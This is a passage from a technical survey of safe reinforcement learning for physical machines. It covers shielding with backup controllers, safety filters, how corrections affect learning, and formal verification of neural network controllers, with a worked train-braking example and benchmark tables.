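The behavior of a physical machine can rarely be predicted exactly. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random dynamics, but still starts from a known model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) have the agent learn the model from its own experience. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value along with its uncertainty, which is larger where there is little data.

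The shield predicts which states the system would reach if it took the learner's action and then followed the backup controller for up to N steps. Each prediction is a region that should contain the true state with high probability. The learner may act if all these regions lie within the safe states and the last one lies within the backup's invariant set.

For the train, suppose the predicted stopping point has a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the permitted risk is 1 in 10,000 per step. The shield then needs a margin of 3.7 standard deviations, or about 1.9 m, so a train travelling at 10 m/s may accelerate only if it has at least 27.3 m left, instead of 25.4 m. The margin shrinks as the agent collects data and the predictions improve.

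Goodall and Belardinelli compute the regions directly because simulating random runs would take too long. To certify a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, the shield would need about 46,000 simulated runs without a failure before every decision.

The theorem adds up the permitted risks of all steps. Over 200 steps at 1 in 10,000 each, the chance of a violation is at most 2%, provided that the Gaussian process states its uncertainty correctly and the prediction errors follow a bell curve. (The formula for the size of the regions is also too optimistic in several dimensions. It uses the radius for a single variable. With the four variables of a cart and pole, a region of that radius contains about 99.2% of the probability, not 99.99%.)

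The method also starts with a backup controller and an invariant set that are valid for every possible disturbance. Someone must therefore know the system well enough to verify both, even though the agent learns the rest of the model itself.

In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's tasks, a cart had to move at a target speed while keeping its pole upright. The results at the end of training were:

| Method | Average reward | Measured safety |
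|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process shield | 30.7 | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 43.2 | 100% |
| Dynamic model predictive shielding | 65.1 | 100% |
| CPO (constrained learner) | 152 | 98.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian (constrained learner) | 171 | 81.1% |

The two predictive shields had exact models and ran without noise, so they had an easier problem than the Gaussian-process shield. The constrained learners had no model and no backup, and only limited the expected number of violations.

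CPO earned about five times as much reward as the Gaussian-process shield, and its measured safety equalled the 98% that the theorem guarantees for the shield. If a fall does little harm, CPO is clearly the better choice here. But its 98% is a measurement, which doesn't bound the risk if conditions change. One failure in 50 runs would also be far too many for an expensive machine or one that works near people.

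The amount of reward lost by enforcing safety varied between tasks. In a task where an underpowered car had to climb a hill without hitting a wall behind it, the Gaussian-process shield achieved a reward of 91.3, compared with 73.2 for PPO-Lagrangian and −30.4 for CPO.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward, the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for not falling, but the learner never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup controller and the size of its invariant set. The 100% safety figures also leave out violations from early training, which may be the ones that matter most for a physical machine. The Gaussian-process shield allowed some during that period because its model was still inaccurate.

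### Learning the backup and following temporal rules

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends recovery-based shielding to rules that depend on history. An automaton tracks the relevant history, as in shields computed from temporal logic. The agent learns two policies at once, one for the task and a backup trained only to avoid violations. It may take an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup is below a limit for that step.

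The limits for all steps must add up to no more than ε, the permitted risk for the whole run. For a run without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a limit of 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) for step t, counting from t = 0. With ε = 5%, this allows a risk of about 3% in the first step but only about three in a million in the hundredth, so the agent soon becomes very cautious. Their practical version subtracts only each step's immediate risk from ε, which leaves more for later steps.

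Their safety theorem has a gap because it doesn't count the backup's own initial risk against the risk budget ε. Suppose ε is 5% and the run has two steps, each with a limit of 2.5%. In the first step, the shield rejects the learner's action, and the backup's action causes a violation in 4% of runs. In the other 96%, the system reaches a state where the backup has no risk, and the learner may take an action with a 2.4% risk. The total risk is 4% + 96% × 2.4% = 6.3%, although every condition of the theorem holds. An engineer can close the gap by deducting the backup's initial risk from the 5% before dividing the rest between the steps.

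The method has three modes. In the first, the transition probabilities are known, and only this mode aims to keep within the limit from the start of training. In the second, the agent estimates the probabilities from data, and the guarantee applies once it has tried every action in every state often enough. For 100 states, a 20-step horizon and a permitted error of 0.1%, the formula gives more than 10¹⁰ visits to each state-action pair, up to a constant factor. In the third, the agent estimates the risks directly without a model, and these estimates become reliable only in the long run.

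With known probabilities, RECREG earned more reward in all four test environments than ProbShield, the earlier shield in which the agent divides its risk budget among the possible next states. In one grid world, RECREG earned 26.3 and ProbShield earned 19.0. RECREG's measured safety met the target in three environments. In the fourth it was 95.1%, about one error bar below the 96% target.

A neural-network version played *Seaquest* under the rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. It had a low violation rate and earned more reward than the other methods tested. Its safety depends on how accurate the learned model is, so the result is encouraging but not a guarantee.

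### Backup controllers in aircraft and robots

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had entered service on F-16s in autumn 2014, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot, and the backup is a fixed recovery manoeuvre.

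The Boeing 777's flight control software has a normal controller and a backup. Sha reports that the normal controller is new and complex, while the backup is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

Hobbs and colleagues also list applications in road vehicles, walking robots, robot arms, spacecraft and air traffic control. They use the broader term "run-time assurance", which includes systems that adjust an unsafe command as well as those that switch to a backup.

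The two aircraft are good evidence that engineers can make such a system reliable enough for service. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because a human or conventional software flies them. A backup could still help with certifying a learned controller. Commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which nobody can show by testing a neural network. With a backup, engineers can verify the protection once and don't have to repeat the work when the main controller changes, which for a learner happens with every policy update.

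Recent research on robots and vehicles extends the architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) considers how to design the two controllers and the switch between them so that a machine follows its planned path stably as well as safely. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception and lets the learned and verified components cooperate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) considers systems with several candidate controllers and points out that a safe switch depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the backup can recover.

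### How this differs from justified speculative control

For the train, JSC and model predictive shielding allow acceleration under the same condition, because full braking is the best possible backup. In JSC, someone proves in advance that a whole set of actions is safe, and at run time the controller monitor only evaluates a formula. Model predictive shielding instead starts with one trusted plan and tests at every step whether it would still work.

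The advance proof covers many versions of the machine and a range of disturbances, while a single simulation covers only one trajectory for one set of parameter values. To allow for disturbances, the shield would have to compute every state the system could reach during the recovery, which takes longer and makes the shield more conservative.

The simulation is easier to adapt to complicated surroundings than an advance proof. A robot that enters a room full of furniture can simulate its braking path past the furniture it sees, whereas an engineer using JSC would need a proof that covers all such arrangements. A backup controller is usually more practical for a robot that can always stop but works in changing surroundings, though the advance proof seems worth the effort for a machine with simple, well-understood equations.

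The two methods also respond differently when the model is wrong. In the wet-road example, both let the car accelerate, and its weakened brakes then can't stop it in time. After the first second of braking, JSC lifts its restrictions, so the learner may accelerate again and hit the obstacle at 9.2 m/s. Model predictive shielding has no model monitor and never detects the error. But its simulations now predict a collision whatever the learner proposes, so the backup keeps braking and the car hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s.

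## How does correcting an action change what the agent learns?

The methods described so far all prevent unsafe actions, but they differ in what the system does instead. This affects which situations the agent encounters and what it learns from them, so two methods with equally strong safety proofs can produce agents of very different quality.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to enforce safety. In the formulas below, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and Safe(s) is the set of actions verified as safe in that state.

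Masking lets the learner choose only from Safe(s). With a finite list of actions, the unsafe ones get probability zero and the others grow in proportion:

π_mask(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s),

where the sum runs over the safe actions a′. Suppose a policy would brake with a probability of 20%, hold its speed with 30% and accelerate with 50%. If accelerating is unsafe, the masked policy brakes with 40% and holds its speed with 60%.

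Replacement lets the learner propose any action a, and swaps it if it is unsafe:

executed action = a if a is in Safe(s), otherwise ψ(s).

Here ψ(s) is either a random safe action or the action of a backup controller.

Projection executes the safe action nearest to the proposal:

executed action = the â in Safe(s) that minimises dist(a, â).

The difference is visible when the train can choose any acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s². At 10 m/s with 20 m left, holding its speed for one second uses 10 m and leaves exactly the 10 m it needs to stop. The safe accelerations therefore range from −5 to 0 m/s².

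| Method | Learner proposes +1 (unsafe) | Learner proposes −1 (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a backup | −5 | −1 |
| Replacement at random | any value from −5 to 0 | −1 |
| Projection | 0 | −1 |
| Masking by rescaling | −0.7 | −2.1 |

The last row uses a version of masking that Krasowski and colleagues propose for continuous actions. It maps the full range of actions into the safe range, which also changes proposed actions that were already safe.

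JSC uses masking as long as its model fits. Shields placed before the learner also use masking, while shields placed after it use replacement. Krasowski and colleagues classify both the original shields of Alshiekh and colleagues and Bastani's model predictive shielding as replacement.

Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, or at least a large part of it, while replacement needs only one safe action, such as the output of a backup controller.

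### Barrier functions and predictive filters

Control engineers call a component that corrects unsafe actions a safety filter. Many safety filters use projection, and most of these define the safe actions in one of two ways.

A control barrier function h measures how far the system is from the edge of an invariant set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. In the form that Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use, an action is allowed if

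ḣ ≥ −γ(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge, but ever more slowly, and at the edge itself h may not decrease at all. (Krasowski and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign, which would force the system to keep moving away from the edge.)

For the train, h can be the distance left minus the braking distance v²/2B. With γ(h) = h, the condition becomes a ≤ B(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s, the train is unrestricted with 30 m left, may not accelerate with 20 m left, must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more with 15 m left, and must brake fully with 10 m left.

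If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the nearest allowed action is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Finding h is harder, especially among moving obstacles. The condition must also hold at every instant, but a real controller updates its action only at intervals. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error approaches zero as the intervals shrink, for a simplified robot whose velocity the controller sets directly.

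A predictive safety filter searches for a whole sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{L−1}. It keeps a₀ as close as possible to the learner's proposal, subject to three constraints:

- each predicted state follows from the previous one according to the model
- every predicted state is safe
- the last one lies in a known invariant set.

The system carries out only a₀ and then repeats the search. If the search fails, it continues with the last plan that worked. Model predictive shielding tests one fixed backup controller, so it may reject an action even when the system could have recovered another way. The search takes more computing time during operation than a barrier function does, but *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out that the search needs less work in advance.

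### What the learner gets to explore

Suppose an untrained policy proposes every acceleration between −5 and 2 equally often when the train has 20 m left. Two sevenths of its proposals, those above 0, are unsafe. Projection changes all of them to 0, and a braking backup changes them all to −5. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range, which encourages exploration but makes it harder for the learner to use what it has already learned. Rescaling preserves the shape of the policy's distribution.

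Projection tends to keep the system near the edge of the safe set. After one second at constant speed, the train is moving at 10 m/s with 10 m left, so full braking is the only safe action. If it had braked for that second instead, it would be moving at 5 m/s with 12.5 m left and could safely choose any acceleration. Krasowski and colleagues observed this effect in experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row left the agent with very few safe actions.

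A filter can also disturb a controller that worked well without it. A controller designed without the filter may keep pushing against a limit, making the machine jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that barrier-function filters can make a system circle endlessly or settle in the wrong place. To avoid this in systems with linear dynamics, they tune the controller and the filter together.

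### What the learner records after a correction

A learning algorithm improves the policy from records of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. After a correction there are two actions to choose from, the proposed one and the executed one. Suppose the learner proposed +1, the train executed 0 and the reward was r. Krasowski and colleagues describe four options:

| Option | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
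|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1 | r |
| Adaption penalty | +1 | r minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 0 | r |
| Both | +1, and separately 0 | r minus a penalty, and separately r |

The recorded next state is always the one that followed the executed action. Recording that action therefore describes the physics correctly, but it can bias updates in algorithms such as PPO, which require actions drawn from the current policy. Algorithms that can learn from another policy's data are less affected.

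The naive option has a different problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. Projection turns proposals of +0.1, +1 and +2 into the same action, so all three get the same reward. The learner then has no reason to prefer +0.1, although +0.1 is much closer to being safe, and the learner's proposals can drift far into the unsafe range. A penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction solves this, because the penalty for +2 is 400 times the penalty for +0.1.

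Engineers can also build the projection into the policy and calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. In the train example, changing a proposal that is well inside the unsafe range doesn't change the executed action, so the learner again gets no guidance. Markgraf and colleagues found that this hurt learning more than treating the filter as part of the environment, where errors in the learner's value estimates can accidentally provide some guidance. With extra terms that discourage corrections, the built-in version matched or beat the environment version for policies without randomness, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

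### The benchmark comparison

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each and the same set of safe states for every method. Their study, last revised in 2023, is still the natural baseline.

The verified methods never violated safety, but the unprotected learners did, even after their training had converged. On the quadrotor, which was the more informative task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average. The penalty option worked best for both replacement and projection, and the agents trained with it outperformed the average unprotected learner. Recording the executed action improved results for projection but worsened them for replacement.

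The main ranking does not necessarily apply to other training options or tasks. It comes from training with the naive option, in which projection is subject to aliasing. Both tasks also reward the agent for staying near a resting point well inside the safe set, so a strong correction towards that point loses little reward. A task that requires working close to a limit could favour projection, which changes the proposed action as little as possible.

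The result for masking depends partly on how restrictive the rescaling was. The version in the benchmark requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. For the train with 20 m left, that would reduce the safe range to between −3 and 0, which excludes full braking. Masking performed well with a finite list of actions, which is the case that matters for JSC.

Jin and colleagues still cited the benchmark in 2025 as evidence for replacement. Markgraf and colleagues' results refine the benchmark's advice on penalties. They tested projection on four tasks, and penalties usually helped. But on a navigation task where the shortest safe path runs close to obstacles, penalties slightly reduced one algorithm's reward, which had already been good without them. A large penalty could also make performance on the pendulum task much worse.

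A backup action with a penalty therefore seems a sensible first choice when actions are continuous, and masking when there is a short list of actions. Projection makes more sense for a team that already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. Krasowski and colleagues warn that small numerical errors can leave the projection without a solution, so it still needs a backup.

### Does enforcement slow down learning?

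Enforcement usually reduces the number of steps an agent needs to learn, although each step takes longer to compute. In the benchmark, protected agents started with higher rewards and converged about as fast as, or faster than, unprotected ones.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. They combined a predictive filter with a penalty for corrections and started every training run from a state the filter could certify. Ordinary agents needed 2.5 times as many steps as agents trained with the filter and safe starts to reach a return of 200 out of a possible 250. But with all three changes, each step took about five times as long, so reaching that return probably took about twice as much computing time. In a more detailed simulator, where the simulation took most of the time, ordinary training steps were only 13% faster. On a real drone the extra computation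 matters even less, because flying takes up most of the training time.

The benefit also depends on how often the agent would otherwise explore unsafe actions. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car on two tasks. In the first, which rewarded driving fast around a circle close to walls, a filter that simulated a recovery for each action made learning substantially faster. The gain was smaller in the second, where the car had to reach a goal and often had a path with no obstacles. The car never violated a constraint under this filter, but it sometimes did under another filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety.

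Oh and colleagues also prove that an agent trained with a perfect filter can eventually reach the same reward as the best safe policy. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could lead out of the largest invariant set. It never changes the actions of a safe policy, so every safe policy remains available during training. Any policy becomes safe when it runs through the filter, so no filtered policy can reach a higher reward than the best safe policy.

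Real filters are rarely perfect, and an overcautious one can rule out the best safe policy. The Hopper experiment was an extreme example of this. The theorem also covers only the final result, not the speed of learning.

### Can the filter come off after training?

An agent that trains behind a filter never experiences the consequences of its unsafe actions. Suppose a train is rewarded for speed, and its learner always proposes full acceleration. The filter brakes in time on every run, so the learner gets good rewards and no signal to change its policy. Without the filter, the same policy would drive the train past e.

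The drone experiments show how strong this dependence can be. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their agents with and without the filter:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

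The agent with a penalty weight of 1 performed best in normal operation but lost 85% of its return when the filter was removed. A weight of 10 preserved the average return, although the results varied much more without the filter. Every type of agent violated the constraints without the filter. Stronger penalties made violations rarer but didn't eliminate them, so a good return without the filter is not evidence of safety.

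This was a demanding test because the drone could not follow the full figure of eight without going slightly outside the permitted area. An agent might depend less on its filter in a task where safe behaviour is also the most rewarding.

One reply is that dependence on the filter does no harm if the filter stays on. Oh and colleagues recommend keeping it on, and their theorem requires it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to competition in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They trained four-legged robots for a game in which each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, agents that used the same filter in training and operation won more often than agents trained with eight other safe-learning methods. This shows that a filter need not make an agent less competitive, but their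 filter is a learned approximation and gives no hard guarantee.

Yang and colleagues take the opposite view for humanoid robots, which have limited computing power and noisy sensors. They use a barrier-function filter only during simulated training and reward the policy for proposing actions that already satisfy the barrier condition. A real Unitree G1 humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to respect a constraint, but their theorem covers the filter, not the policy running without it. A team that wants a hard guarantee has to leave the filter on or verify the finished policy separately.

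JSC also lifts the restriction during operation whenever the model monitor returns false, and the learner may then have no experience with the actions that the mask excluded. A penalty for corrections wouldn't help, because a masked learner never proposes an unsafe action and so is never corrected. Training in a simulator that sometimes departs from the model would give the learner some experience with these actions before it needs them on a real machine.

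## Can the learned policy itself be proved safe?

If an agent learns in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, engineers can train it without a filter and then try to prove that the finished policy is safe. If the proof succeeds, the policy needs no filter in operation. However, the proof applies to one fixed set of network weights, so it does not cover the training or any later update.

### Checking the network by itself

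Most control networks consist of layers that compute weighted sums and apply a simple function to each result. The most common function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which is either on, leaving a positive input unchanged, or off, replacing a negative input with zero. For any fixed combination of on and off ReLUs, the whole network is a linear formula.

To verify a network N, an engineer writes a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q that describes unwanted outputs. The verifier then searches for an input x that satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). If it proves that none exists, the network never produces an unwanted output on the inputs covered by P. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) notes that this problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

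The train is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it is moving at 10 m/s with d metres left, and training has produced a policy network with two ReLUs:

a = −5 + 0.5 · max(0, d − 12) − 0.5 · max(0, d − 26)

The train brakes fully at up to 12 m, accelerates fully from 26 m, and changes its acceleration steadily in between. If it applies acceleration a for one second and then brakes, it needs

(10 + a/2) + (10 + a)²/10 = 20 + 2.5a + a²/10

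metres to stop. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions. For a between −5 and 2, this distance is never more than 21 + 2.2a, so it is enough to show that d ≥ 21 + 2.2a.

| Distance left | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Acceleration a | Spare distance, d − (21 + 2.2a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 m | off | off | −5 | d − 10, at least 0 |
| 12 to 26 m | on | off | 0.5d − 11 | 3.2 − 0.1d, at least 0.6 m |
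| over 26 m | on | on | 2 | d − 25.4, at least 0.6 m |

The spare distance is never negative, so the train can still stop after any action the network chooses at 10 m/s.

Suppose further training moves the two thresholds from 12 and 26 m to 11 and 25 m. With 25 m left, the new network accelerates fully, although doing so safely requires 25.4 m. The verifier finds this counterexample and another at 23 m, where the network chooses a = 1. The second is spurious because the linear condition is an approximation that requires 23.2 m there, while the train needs only 22.6 m.

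A full proof must treat speed as another input and cover every state in the invariant set, because the train doesn't stay at 10 m/s. The result then holds for unlimited time, by induction. Without an invariant set, an input-output check proves much less. A network that always brakes within 10 m of e passes the check "never accelerate within 10 m of e", but the train may arrive there too fast to stop.

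Two ReLUs gave three possible cases, but 270 ReLUs have about 10⁸¹ combinations of on and off, so a verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints so that it could leave a ReLU undecided and split it into two cases only when necessary. They used it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex.

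Many newer tools work with bounds. If the input z to a ReLU lies between −2 and 18, its output can't exceed 0.9(z + 2). The tool α,β-CROWN carries such linear bounds through the whole network on a graphics processor and adjusts their slopes to tighten them. Where the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases. It came first among seven ranked tools in the 2025 competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), where a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

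The size of network that a verifier can handle depends heavily on how much of the input range it must check. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that some tools scale to hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only for small changes around one given input. Checks over the whole input range, which a safety proof needs, had reached networks of about 100 ReLUs outside control applications.

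### Following the network and the machine together

Reachability analysis, which does not need an invariant set, starts with a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe when started from any of the initial states, but only up to the last step computed.

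The sets have to be larger than the true ones to be computable, and the excess grows. For example, when the train is moving at 10 m/s with 20 to 22 m left, the original network outputs an acceleration between −1 and 0. A simple analysis that records only the range of each variable gives 10 to 12.5 m left and a speed of 9 to 10 m/s after one second. Those ranges include 10 m left at 10 m/s, which leaves no margin. But the train never reaches that state. If it starts with 20 m left, it brakes gently and ends up with 10.5 m left at 9 m/s. If it starts with 22 m left, it ends up with 12 m left at 10 m/s. In both cases it has at least 2 m to spare. The analysis loses that margin in one step because it doesn't track how the acceleration depends on the distance.

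In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) bound later states with linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances, which preserves the connection between distance and acceleration. Their tool, CLIPPER, also encloses the machine's nonlinear equations between linear bounds, so it can analyse the network and the machine as a single calculation. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits either a neuron's range or the range of a state variable at some time step.

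They compared six tools on 12 standard problems. Four of the problems have requirements that turn out to be false. The others include:

| System | State variables | Time steps | Fastest proof by any tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 2.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 13.3 s |
| Navigation (first variant) | 4 | 30 | 265.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | none |
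| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | none |

The largest systems with a successful proof had six state variables. CLIPPER also computed the reachable states of a 12-variable aircraft model in under 15 seconds, but the aircraft's safety requirement was one of those that did not hold. No tool solved the docking problem, which has only four variables, so the number of variables isn't the only obstacle. Progress on the easier problems has been fast, though. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, whereas two older tools that use exact case splits took about 66 minutes and 4.5 hours.

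The comparison used a simplified model of time, in which each variable changes at a constant rate during a step. If a train moving at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² during a one-second step, it travels 11 m, but the model gives 10 m. The proofs apply to the simplified system, so proving a real machine safe also requires either a bound on the difference or an analysis in continuous time.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes such an analysis. At each decision, a network verifier bounds the controller's output. The analysis then holds that output constant until the next decision and approximates the solutions of the machine's differential equations using polynomials with an explicit error bound. The resulting sets of reachable states also cover the time between decisions.

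Even so, these guarantees cover only a finite time horizon, which Teuber and colleagues note is usually seconds rather than minutes or hours. That may be enough for a landing manoeuvre, but a cruise control should be safe however long the trip lasts.

### Copying the network into a simpler policy

A decision tree or a short program is much easier to verify than a network. Here is a tree for the train, valid at every speed:

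- If the speed is at most 10 m/s and more than 26 m are left, accelerate.
- Otherwise, brake.

Accelerating requires at most 25.4 m, at the highest permitted speed, so the first rule is safe. Braking is always safe inside the invariant set. Together, these facts prove the tree safe for an unlimited time. Performance suffers, however, because the tree brakes whenever the train exceeds 10 m/s, and a train that stops less than 26 m from e never moves again.

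One way to get a decision tree that performs well is to train it to imitate a trained network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this with an algorithm called VIPER. It repeatedly runs the current tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree visited, and trains a new tree on all the records so far. It gives more weight to states where a bad action would greatly reduce the reward. The researchers proved that one tree never loses a simplified game of Pong and that another keeps a cart-pole system stable.

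The proof applies to the tree, not to the network it imitates, so engineers must deploy the tree. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhu, Xiong, Magill and Jagannathan (2019), describes a way to keep using the network. Their algorithm searches for a short program that behaves like the network, together with an invariant set within which the program is provably safe. If the search fails for some initial states, the algorithm looks for another program to cover them. A monitor lets the network act as long as the next state would be inside the invariant set, and otherwise the program takes over. This guarantees safety without a time limit, provided the equations of motion are right, but the program serves as a backup controller and the monitor has to keep running.

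These demonstrations are old and small. The approach seems best suited to policies with a few meaningful inputs, such as distance and speed. A tree imitating a network that reads camera images would need far more branches, each testing individual pixels.

### Training a certificate along with the policy

An invariant set is often hard to find by hand, so researchers also train a second network to represent one. This network computes a function h of the state. For a fixed policy, h is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

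- h ≥ 0 in every initial state
- h < 0 in every unsafe state
- whenever h ≥ 0, it is still at least 0 after the policy's next action.

The states with h ≥ 0 then form an invariant set under that policy. This is proved before the system runs and means that the policy never needs correcting, whereas the previous section used a barrier function to correct actions while the system runs.

A Lyapunov function V is usually used to prove that the system settles at a target state, which is a liveness property. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases with every step. It can also prove safety, because a system that starts in a region where V is below some fixed value never leaves that region. If the region contains no unsafe states, the system stays safe.

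Training adjusts the policy and the certificate together so that the conditions hold in sampled states. A verifier then searches for a state that violates one of them, and any counterexample goes into the training data. Suppose the candidate certificate for the train is h = d − 0.08v², which implies that the train can stop from 10 m/s in 8 m. After one second of full braking, the train has 0.5 m left at 5 m/s, and h has fallen from 0 to −1.5. The verifier reports the starting state, and training raises the coefficient. At 0.1, the certificate is correct for a policy that brakes fully.

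Proving a policy safe requires a final check over all states, not just good results on sampled ones. This check, which must cover the policy, the certificate and the machine's equations together, is the bottleneck. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that comparable work with unlimited-time guarantees had not handled networks with more than 30 neurons, and that verification in continuous time had succeeded only for simple linear controllers. Some papers on learned certificates skip the final check, so they provide no hard guarantee.

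The checking tools have improved since. The α,β-CROWN team reports in its entry for the 2025 competition that a new technique that discards parts of the search space that cannot contain a counterexample reduces the problem size and total running time by more than half for neural Lyapunov functions. Because the problem can grow exponentially, this may only let the tools verify slightly larger systems.

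### Proving that the network stays inside a dL envelope

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer avoid the search for a certificate by reusing the proofs behind justified speculative control (JSC). They start from a control envelope that someone has already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. This proof supplies an invariant Inv and a controller monitor CM. For a network N, they then check the formula

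Inv(s) → CM(N(s), s)

for every state s. It states that in every state inside the invariant set, the network chooses an action that the controller monitor would permit. The hand check of the train network was an instance of this formula, restricted to one speed.

If the formula holds, their theorem gives

init → [(N; plant)*] safe,

which is the original safety claim with the network in place of the nondeterministic controller. The proof is the same induction as for JSC, except that the advance check of the network replaces the controller monitor. The result is a hard guarantee without a time limit, and it includes the continuous motion between decisions. The system needs no action filter while the model holds.

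The theorem prover handles the differential equations once, so the network verifier never has to handle them. After retraining, engineers keep the dL proof and repeat only the network check.

The check is harder than the usual kind because the formula contains squared speeds and many nested conditions. The team's tool, N³V, encloses each nonlinear condition between linear ones and divides the input space into regions that an ordinary network verifier can handle. For one aircraft network, a naive division could produce up to 39 trillion queries, whereas N³V needed about 19,000. N³V then uses exact arithmetic to discard spurious counterexamples, such as the one at 23 m in the train example. For ReLU networks with polynomial conditions, the method always eventually gives the right answer.

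In a cruise-control example, the researchers trained a network with 256 ReLUs. Using the tool, they found that the network chose an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the runs inside the unsafe regions. The retrained network was safe everywhere except when the cars were almost touching and their relative speed was low. They suggest guarding this small region with an emergency brake.

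Verifying the rest took 124 seconds. For comparison, only one of four reachability tools succeeded on a sample containing 0.009% of the states, and it needed 711 seconds to prove that the original network was safe for a tenth of a second. The tools came from a 2022 competition, and newer ones would probably do better. N³V also had an easier task in one respect, because the dL proof had already dealt with the motion.

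The eight largest networks in the study, with 270 ReLUs each, advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network handles a different previous piece of advice. Two passed the check against an intruder in level flight, in about 20 minutes each, and the other six failed. In one failure, the network advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. Listing every unsafe region took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. The two successful proofs leave out the advice "clear of conflict", and both networks had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

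### Do trained networks pass?

Learned policies usually fail verification, even if they do well in tests. Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. The five best agents for one task had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe behaviour in all five. None of the hundreds of networks they analysed was safe for every input.

In another of Teuber and colleagues' examples, a network that steered an airship through gusts of wind didn't crash in 30,000 time steps, but it still chose potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space. These actions led to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which were very rare in the simulator's random wind.

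Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a car on a highway. The verifier found 14,917 unsafe regions in their first network, and simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. When the car in front braked hard, the unprotected network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs that began in states from which a safe controller could have avoided an accident. With JSC it never crashed, and the same was true with a monitor that switched to a fallback action. (They had relaxed JSC's model monitor to a check of the invariant set, since the simulator deviated from the model so often that the original rule would have lifted the restrictions most of the time.)

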